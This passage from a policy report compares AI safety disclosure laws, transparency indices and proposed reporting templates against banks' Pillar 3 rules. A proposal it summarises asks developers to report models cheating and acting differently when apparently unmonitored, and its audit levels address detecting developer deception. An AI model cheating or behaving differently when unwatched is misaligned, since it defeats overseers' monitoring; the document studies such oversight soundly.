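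The framework is a separate public document in which a large developer explains how it handles ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the internal use of its models. It also sets out the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, and summarises the results in its own words. A bank with an internal model has similar freedom over its estimates but must enter them in prescribed rows.

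The California legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that not all developers reported consistently, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law's requirements make reporting mandatory but hardly standardise it. They prescribe no layout, unit, test or minimum level of detail for the risk summaries, and a developer can comply by including the information in a system card.

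*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes this freedom as deliberate. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence for public bodies to check. One of the main choices California still has to make is how detailed the frameworks should be. A large developer also violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague.

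#### What the public does not see

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, before or without a public release. They send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public has no right to see these summaries.

Reports of critical safety incidents are confidential too. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to the office, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is so narrow that the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymize and combine the information, so readers will not be able to tell whether one developer had more incidents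 than another.

A developer may black out information in its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Pillar 3 similarly requires a bank to explain its omissions, but allows it to withhold confidential items only in exceptional cases.

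SB 53 requires no external audit. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish the seven items, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that could make outside checks more common. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Connecticut and Virginia also have state-recognised frameworks for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

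### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). The act copies most of California's definitions and publication requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require "identical". They are nearly identical, but New York also requires a framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A developer with a sufficiently detailed framework could use the same documents in both states.

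The laws differ more in how the states administer them:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Other schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer decides | The state office must agree |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
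| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Power to require more publication | Not in SB 53 | Yes |

The last difference matters most for comparability. New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, and lets that office consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore try to introduce common fields for risk assessments without a new law. In California, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that the Department of Technology would recommend updates to SB 53 each year. But under the law, the department advises only on three definitions, which determine who has to report and for which models.

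New York already has one form with set items, a disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a listed company must name everyone who owns 50% or more. The form has no item on what the developer's models can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

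New York's new AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

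State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May that would go further by setting minimum standards for developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials, but not the public, compare developers.

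Illinois has the strictest checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows the same "core regulatory template" as the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). These audits could establish whether a developer followed its own framework, but frameworks would still differ, so two developers could both pass after using different thresholds and tests.

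### Two system cards side by side

The following table compares Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 with the one OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Both came out before SB 53 took effect, but they cover the subjects that the law now requires large developers to summarise:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for help with weapons | "ASL-3": significant help for people with a basic technical background | "High": meaningful help for a novice in causing severe harm |
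| Conclusion on biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it added protections | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but added protections as a precaution |
| Main evidence | Several kinds of test, including the trial with human participants | Mainly questions on biology and laboratory problems, plus outside tests |
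| Conclusion on cyberattacks | Tested, but Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold | Tested and below OpenAI's "High" threshold |
| Outside evaluators | Several, including Apollo Research | Several, including Apollo Research and METR |

The table shows that both companies took the risk of biological weapons seriously enough to add protections, but it does not show which model would help an attacker more. The thresholds sound similar, but each company wrote its own and decided what evidence would meet it. The 63% from Anthropic's trial also has no comparable figure from the other company.

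The conclusions about cyberattacks do not match either. GPT-5 was below a "High" threshold that Anthropic's framework did not contain, so that rating does little to show how GPT-5 compares with Anthropic's model. In Pillar 3 terms, the system cards are not comparable in measurement. They are not comparable in format either, because the same item can be in a different place or missing. SB 53 would not have changed this, since it lets each developer choose its own thresholds, tests and layout.

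Different reporting dates also make AI developers harder to compare. Two banks' KM1 templates can describe the same day, but AI developers report when they release a model, and the two cards are more than two months apart. Neither law requires a developer to retest an unchanged model later, when people may have found better ways to use or misuse it.

### The OECD's common questions

At the G7's request, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework in February 2025. It uses a shared questionnaire to monitor how companies follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. The framework's stated aims include making companies' measures against risk comparable.

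According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the telecoms company NTT and several advisory and educational institutions (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). A second version of the framework also invites reports from companies that only use or supply advanced AI. They can submit a report at any time, and the OECD publishes it. The OECD will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

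Because every organisation answers the same questions, a reader can find two companies' answers on a subject more easily than by searching their system cards. But the answers are mainly free text about the organisation's general practices, not results for a particular model. If two companies say they test for dangerous capabilities before release, the reader does not know which tests they used or how their models performed. Opening the framework to more kinds of organisation makes it more representative of the AI industry, but probably makes the answers less alike.

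### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine providers from 2 August 2026.

Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the code as a voluntary compliance mechanism. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in another way.

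The code's Model Documentation Form looks more like a bank template than anything else in these regimes does. It has set fields for details such as the model's release date, size, inputs and outputs, and the computation and energy used to train it. Marks beside each field show whether the information is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. No field is specifically for the public, although the code encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information. The provider keeps the form up to date and gives the authorities the information meant for them when they ask for it.

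The other document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider has to describe the model, its tests and safeguards, the role of outside evaluators, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The provider sends the report to the AI Office around the time of release and, if the model is among its most capable, updates the report at least every six months.

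The EU's report is updated every six months, which makes it more like a bank's regular reporting than a system card is, but the public does not receive the full text. Signatories must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. Providers largely decide how to structure each subject, so even the AI Office may find two reports hard to compare.

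### The EU's training data template

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The duty covers free and open-source models and applies whether or not the provider has signed the code. Providers must complete a common form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), before they put the model on the EU market. The form includes a version number and links to earlier versions, so readers can follow changes.

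The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the form into three parts:

| Part | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| General information | The provider, the model, the types of training data and their approximate size |
| Data sources | Public and private datasets, websites, user data and data that other AI models generated |
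| Data processing | Measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content |

The main purpose is to help people exercise their rights. A newspaper, for example, could find out whether a provider had used its website and then decide whether to take action. The Commission asks for more detail on public datasets than on licensed ones because the owner of licensed data already knows about the deal.

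The provider reports the size of each type of training data only as one of three broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two models could be in the same range even if one was trained on a thousand times as much text as the other. The seven ranges for default risk in template CR6 give a reader much more detail about a bank's loans.

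The list of websites is more detailed. A provider must name the top 10% of the internet domains from which it collected content, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or the top 1,000. But a percentage produces lists that are not strictly comparable. Suppose two large providers each copied the same amount from a newspaper's website, and each copied more from 50 other sites:

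| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Domains copied | 1,000 | 400 |
| Domains the provider must name | 100 | 40 |
| The newspaper's rank | 51st | 51st |
| Is the newspaper on the list? | Yes | No |

A reader could easily conclude that only Provider A had used the newspaper. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers answer rights holders who ask about an unlisted site.

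The form does not reveal the exact mix of sources or the individual works, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Providers must name a third party's private dataset only if its use is publicly known or they want to make it known. Otherwise, a general description is enough.

The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can demand corrections. It will not check the training data work by work, so a complete form does not prove that the list of sources is accurate. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

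The European Commission planned to offer an online form. Its download page provides the English template as a Word document and the other language versions as PDFs. Neither format makes it easy to collect the answers for 50 models.

### The regimes compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, with New York's requirements as they will apply from January:

| Regime | Who reports | What | How often | To whom | Format | Checks | What may be left out | Penalty |
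|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 3 | Internationally active banks | Capital, risks and liquidity | Quarterly to yearly | Public | Fixed and flexible templates, with text | Internal controls and an officer's attestation | Immaterial and, exceptionally, confidential items, with reasons | Set by each country |
| EU documentation form | Signatories of the code | Model properties, training and energy use | Current version on request | Authorities and companies using the model | Set fields | AI Office can request it | No duty to publish | AI Act fines: 3% of turnover or €15 million |
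| EU model report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Tests, safeguards and reasons for release | At release, then regular updates | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Free text on set subjects | AI Office and, often, outside evaluators | Sensitive details in the public summary | AI Act fines, as above |
| EU training summary | All providers of general-purpose models | Training data | Before release, with updates | Public | Set headings, some ranges, mostly text | AI Office may check the form | Exact data mix, individual works, some private datasets | AI Act fines, as above |
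| California | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Seven basic items, risk summaries and a framework | With each new or substantially changed model | Public, but incidents and internal use only to the state | Free text | No compulsory audit | Trade secrets and security matters, with reasons | $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California | As in California, plus ownership | As in California, with ownership every two years | As in California | Free text, with set items for ownership | No compulsory audit | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
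| OECD | Volunteers | General risk practices | At any time | Public | Common questions, mainly free text | No compulsory audit | Whatever the organisation chooses | None |

The EU's training summary comes closest to a fixed public template, because it is compulsory and public, and every provider uses the same headings. Most of the answers are in words, though, so much of it would be a "table" rather than a template under the Basel Committee's definitions. It also has no fields for dangerous capabilities, safety tests, safeguards or incidents. A reader could use the summaries to compare the websites different models were trained on, but would have to search differently organised system cards to find out whether any of the models could help build a weapon.

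## How complete and comparable are AI developers' disclosures?

Researchers have checked AI developers' disclosures against lists of items, as supervisors did with banks' Pillar 3 reports. The researchers wrote their own lists because the legal duties are too general to provide one. Their criteria differ, so a company can do well in one study and badly in another.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

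*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items about their flagship foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models. It is the latest edition of an index that researchers from Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Of the 100 items, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects.

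A company gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail, so disclosing an organisation chart counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation.

Seven companies answered the 100 questions themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

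The table shows the results, including 2024 scores for companies that took part in both years. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
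| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

The three highest scorers do not develop the most capable models. IBM put its model's cost at about $10 million, very little by industry standards. The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues state that these partnerships did not affect the scores, and readers can check each point using the published reports.

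Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Much of this gap reflects cooperation, because only the company can reveal unpublished information. The gap was smaller on six items that any outsider could check, such as whether the company had released the model's weights. On these, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

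### Did transparency fall from 58 to 40?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, which the researchers usually round down to 40. They titled the announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), though they mentioned in the text that the criteria had changed. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) also lists the decline among its findings.

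The companies had changed too. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 14 companies, and only nine of them were in the 2025 edition. Comparing the same companies in both years gives a much smaller fall:

| Companies | Average 2024 | Average 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | –17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | –6.1 |
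| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | –1.9 |

The five developers that dropped out averaged 63 points in 2024, and the four newcomers averaged 22 in 2025. Changes in the sample therefore explain about 11 points of the 17-point fall.

The new criteria make the remaining six points hard to interpret. Of the 100 items, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some criteria became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose points. Other changes made the test easier, such as asking for only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

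Still, some companies published less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still disclosed the type of chips it had used but no longer the number, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. Seven of the nine companies lost points, while large gains by IBM and Writer kept the average from falling further. The evidence supports a decline at several important developers, but not an industry-wide fall of 17 points.

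The earlier rise, from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, should be read with similar caution. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and the companies used them to publish information on an average of 17 items that had not been public before, which added 14 points to the average score. The share of contacted companies that sent a report then fell from 14 of 19 in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025.

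### What is missing, and why

Companies disclosed most about the release of their models and the rules for using them, and least about training data. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only four published an evaluation of risks when they released the model. Good capability results help sell a model, but a published risk could help someone sue the company.

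Outsiders could rarely check the results. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

Some companies explained their omissions, as banks must do under Pillar 3. Anthropic omitted 27 items on the grounds that they were proprietary. Google declined to disclose 30 items and in some cases gave more specific reasons. It argued that figures on computing power, combined with details of the model's design and data, could help competitors copy its methods and attackers find weaknesses. IBM disclosed all 34 items on how it built its model, so full disclosure is possible, but a company with a much more advanced model has more to lose from it.

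Even when two companies earn the same point, a reader may be unable to compare them. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost:

| | IBM | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10 million | $7–8 million |
| Breakdown | $4 million for data processing, $2 million for experiments, $2 million for the main training run, $2 million for later training and related experiments | $6 million for computing power, about $1.5 million for research and development |

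The totals are roughly comparable if both companies included the same kinds of cost, but the breakdowns are not, because IBM's experiments also used computing power and Writer did not report its data processing separately. The index shows that both companies disclosed this information, as if filling in the same cell of a Pillar 3 template, but each decided what to include.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

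In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the structure of documents on five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

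Most of these documents came from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, so the 947 names are weak evidence about the few companies at the frontier. Different headings can also introduce the same information, and software can now recognise many of them as equivalent, as Mamirov and colleagues did when they grouped the names by subject. Missing content is harder to fix. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's design, but only about 65% mentioned a safety evaluation, often in a sentence or two.

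#### Scoring by language model

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic system to score the documentation of 50 models. For each subject on their list, it works as follows:

1. The system writes search queries, such as one about a model's resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safeguards).
2. A search service returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and other public sources.
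3. Three language models independently label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
4. The majority label becomes the result for that subject.
5. The system combines the results into a total, in which safety evaluations count for 25%, critical risks such as help with weapons for 20%, and the other subjects for the rest.

Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could repeat it every week. The university researchers needed a year to cover 13 companies.

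This method is inexpensive, but it can make errors that the majority vote won't catch. The vote protects against an occasional error by one of the three language models. If each were wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, at least two would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. However, all three receive the same search results, so if the search misses a relevant report, or finds one about an older version of the model being assessed, they will probably all make the same mistake. They could also mistake a long description for a thorough one.

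Mamirov and colleagues report no check against human scorers, so the error rate is unknown. Their paper also gives the number of subjects on the list as 23 in the text but 36 in the table of weights.

Wan and colleagues compared an AI search agent with human researchers for the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found more information than the researchers on 13 of the 100 items and less on eight. It was better at finding details scattered across many web pages, and worse at questions that required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but were not, so an expert had to check everything it found. Automated search can improve such a study, but this result gives little reason to trust an automated score that nobody has checked.

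### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades how responsibly AI companies behave, and disclosure is only part of the grade. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies, five of which also answered a survey, and seven experts graded the companies in six areas. The experts chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers can see the evidence but cannot work out how it led to a particular grade.

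On risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, the best grade in that area. The panel's main criticisms apply to all three:

- The institute found no trials for any of the flagship models that measured how much a model helps people to cause harm. Anthropic's card for the older Claude Opus 4 had included one.
- Almost no company had independent experts review its safety evaluations. Some outside testers received money from the developer.
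- Companies revealed little about the risks of using a new model internally. OpenAI alone explained how outside testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that the testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Anthropic also led on information sharing, with a B+. It was the only company to publish both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Of the two, OpenAI published only a specification and xAI only some system prompts.

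The title "information sharing" is slightly misleading, because only two of the area's ten indicators concern technical documents of this kind. Others include whether a company signed the EU's code of practice, answered the institute's own survey, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, and supported AI safety laws. A company could therefore lose marks for opposing regulation even if it published every test result.

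### Disclosures about effects

System cards appear before most people have used a model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) therefore examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, rated progress since 2025 separately for the leading organisations and for the rest:

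| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of rules | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

The first entry for "the rest" is uncertain because Partnership on AI gives both ratings in its summary. More importantly, the ratings measure progress, not the amount disclosed, so an organisation that published nothing in 2025 and a little in 2026 could be rated above one that already published a lot and had little room to improve.

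Partnership on AI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. It is much less clear how common harm is. For example, providers report cases of child sexual abuse material, but readers cannot tell how common most other kinds of misuse are. Providers also measure environmental effects in different ways, so their published figures may not be comparable.

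Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different methods. In their index, companies disclosed an average of only 25% of the items on usage data and 29% of those on impact. Anthropic stood out for publishing an analysis of a million conversations with its model, but no company gave detailed statistics on the total use of its flagship model.

### Do the scores agree?

Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, which allows a direct comparison. The AI Safety Index covers Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud rather than their whole parent companies.

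| Company | Wan and colleagues: total | Wan and colleagues: risk items | Future of Life Institute: information sharing | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 20% | B– | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | B– | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | D– | F |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | D | F |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | D– | F |
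| xAI | 14 | 0% | D | D– |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are ahead of the other five companies in both total score and the grade for information sharing. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. But this depends entirely on the top three, since the correlation among the other five is almost exactly zero.

DeepSeek, for example, earned points from Wan and colleagues for releasing its model's weights and disclosing a relatively large amount about the model's design and training hardware, but none of this counts towards the institute's grade for information sharing.

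Google's results on risk differ for another reason, probably timing. Wan and colleagues gave a point for a risk evaluation only if the company published it with the model, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late. The Future of Life Institute considered evidence up to June 2026, by which time Google had released more documents.

The scores differ most for xAI. The Transparency Index gave it 14 points, joint last, but the Atlas gave it about 80%, level with Anthropic. The Transparency Index scored an older model, Grok 3, and found no disclosure on any of the risk items. The Atlas was written after xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 that concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which are the subjects the Atlas weights most heavily. The company may therefore have improved, and the Atlas would reward that improvement more than the Transparency Index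 would. An error in the automated scoring is also possible. In 2026 the institute's panel still gave xAI a D– for risk assessment, and one expert saw "gaping holes" in its tests, so a document can cover the right subjects without containing strong evidence.

These studies are reasonable grounds for concluding that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose more about safety than Mistral or DeepSeek, but not for ranking the companies more finely or judging whose models are safer.

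### Is the information accurate?

These scores mostly measure whether a company has published something. If a developer reported that its model had refused 99% of dangerous requests when the true figure was 80%, it could still receive full marks. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Some criteria come closer to measuring accuracy because they reward companies that let others check their work. The Transparency Index gives points for reproducible tests, and the institute's panel considers outside reviews. But a company can earn such a point before anyone has repeated the test, and the low scores on these criteria show that outsiders could seldom repeat one. Bank supervisors could ask 32 institutions to assess the same borrowers and then compare the answers. The AI studies compare documents, so they cannot show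 whether two developers would get the same result from the same test.

### Who uses the disclosures?

The scores also do not measure whether anyone read the documents. Direct evidence of use could come from customers who chose a supplier because of its system card, insurers who changed a premium, or investors who reacted to a published risk. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Mamirov and colleagues collected such data.

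Wan and colleagues offer indirect evidence about customers. They found that companies selling mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those serving both businesses and consumers and 23 for those focused on consumers. They suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM, for example, advertises its models as trustworthy and criticises competitors that train on pirated data.

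This explanation is plausible, but the business group has only four companies, and all four wrote their own reports, which raises scores. Amazon, one of the four, scored just 39. Another company refused to take part because it considered such transparency inappropriate for a company that serves other businesses. Such large differences between similar companies would be surprising if customers were putting strong pressure on suppliers.

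The evidence that developers respond to being scored is clearer. AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2 while the researchers were preparing the 2024 index. During the 2025 edition, some companies disclosed for the first time how they protect their models from theft. Separately, British politicians criticized Google's delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 model card, citing the company's earlier public commitments, but noticing that a document is missing takes much less effort than studying a published one.

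## Would a fixed template make AI developers comparable?

The US state laws on frontier AI let each developer choose its own tests and layout, and transparency scores mostly show which subjects a developer writes about. Several groups of researchers have proposed disclosures closer to Pillar 3, covering tests for dangerous capabilities, models that developers use internally, and outside audits.

### STREAM and chemical and biological tests

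McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before settling on the criteria.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what to report |
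|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which score would show that the model lacks a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full abilities) | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the tools available |
| Model performance | 3 | The mean or maximum score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
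| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. For each criterion that applies, a reader gives the report one point, half a point or nothing. For example, a report gets half a point if it includes a confidence interval for the model's score, and a full point if it also states the number of runs. The information must be in the model report itself, so readers don't have to look for it in other papers.

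The standard comes with a three-page template. Developers fill in one part once for the whole report, covering the threats they considered, the model versions and their usual test method, and the other part for each test. Most entries are sentences with blanks. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change the template or use their own structure, so in Basel terms the format is flexible.

STREAM would make it easier to compare how two developers ran their tests, but it would not make the tests the same. It grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a poor test if the report gave experts enough detail to recognise it as poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three model reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

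### Models inside the company

Developers often use their most capable models internally before they release them. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a single report that would suit the California and New York laws and the EU code of practice. In it, the developer argues that internal use is acceptably safe, with evidence on means, motive and opportunity:

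| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves on its own | Results on AI research and software tasks | Cases of cheating, and tests in which the model appears to be unmonitored | The model's permissions, and how staff monitor it |
| An employee misuses the model | How much more it helps than public models | Staff vetting and records of security violations | The number of people with each level of access |

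The report would cover systems riskier than anything the developer has released. If a change undermined the earlier safety argument, the developer would have to update it within 14 days. Otherwise the developer would report every three months, a schedule closer to a bank's than to that of system cards. Developers would not have to include every kind of evidence but should explain what they leave out. Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators or industry groups to turn this into standard templates.

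Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would start with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
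- What share of changes to the software that trains its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

These four questions would let a reader find two developers' answers on the same subject, so the disclosures would be comparable in format. Only the last question requires a figure.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential or need an expert to interpret them. They want auditors to see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, together with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

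| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing versions of one system from outside | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems, or practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's internals | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more |
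| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything of concern | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

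The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels would let readers compare how much evidence supports two audit conclusions. KM1 has no such field, so it doesn't show how thoroughly an outsider has examined a bank's internal model. But an auditor could also be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level would not mean that the company is safe.

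### Is there an agreed quantity to report?

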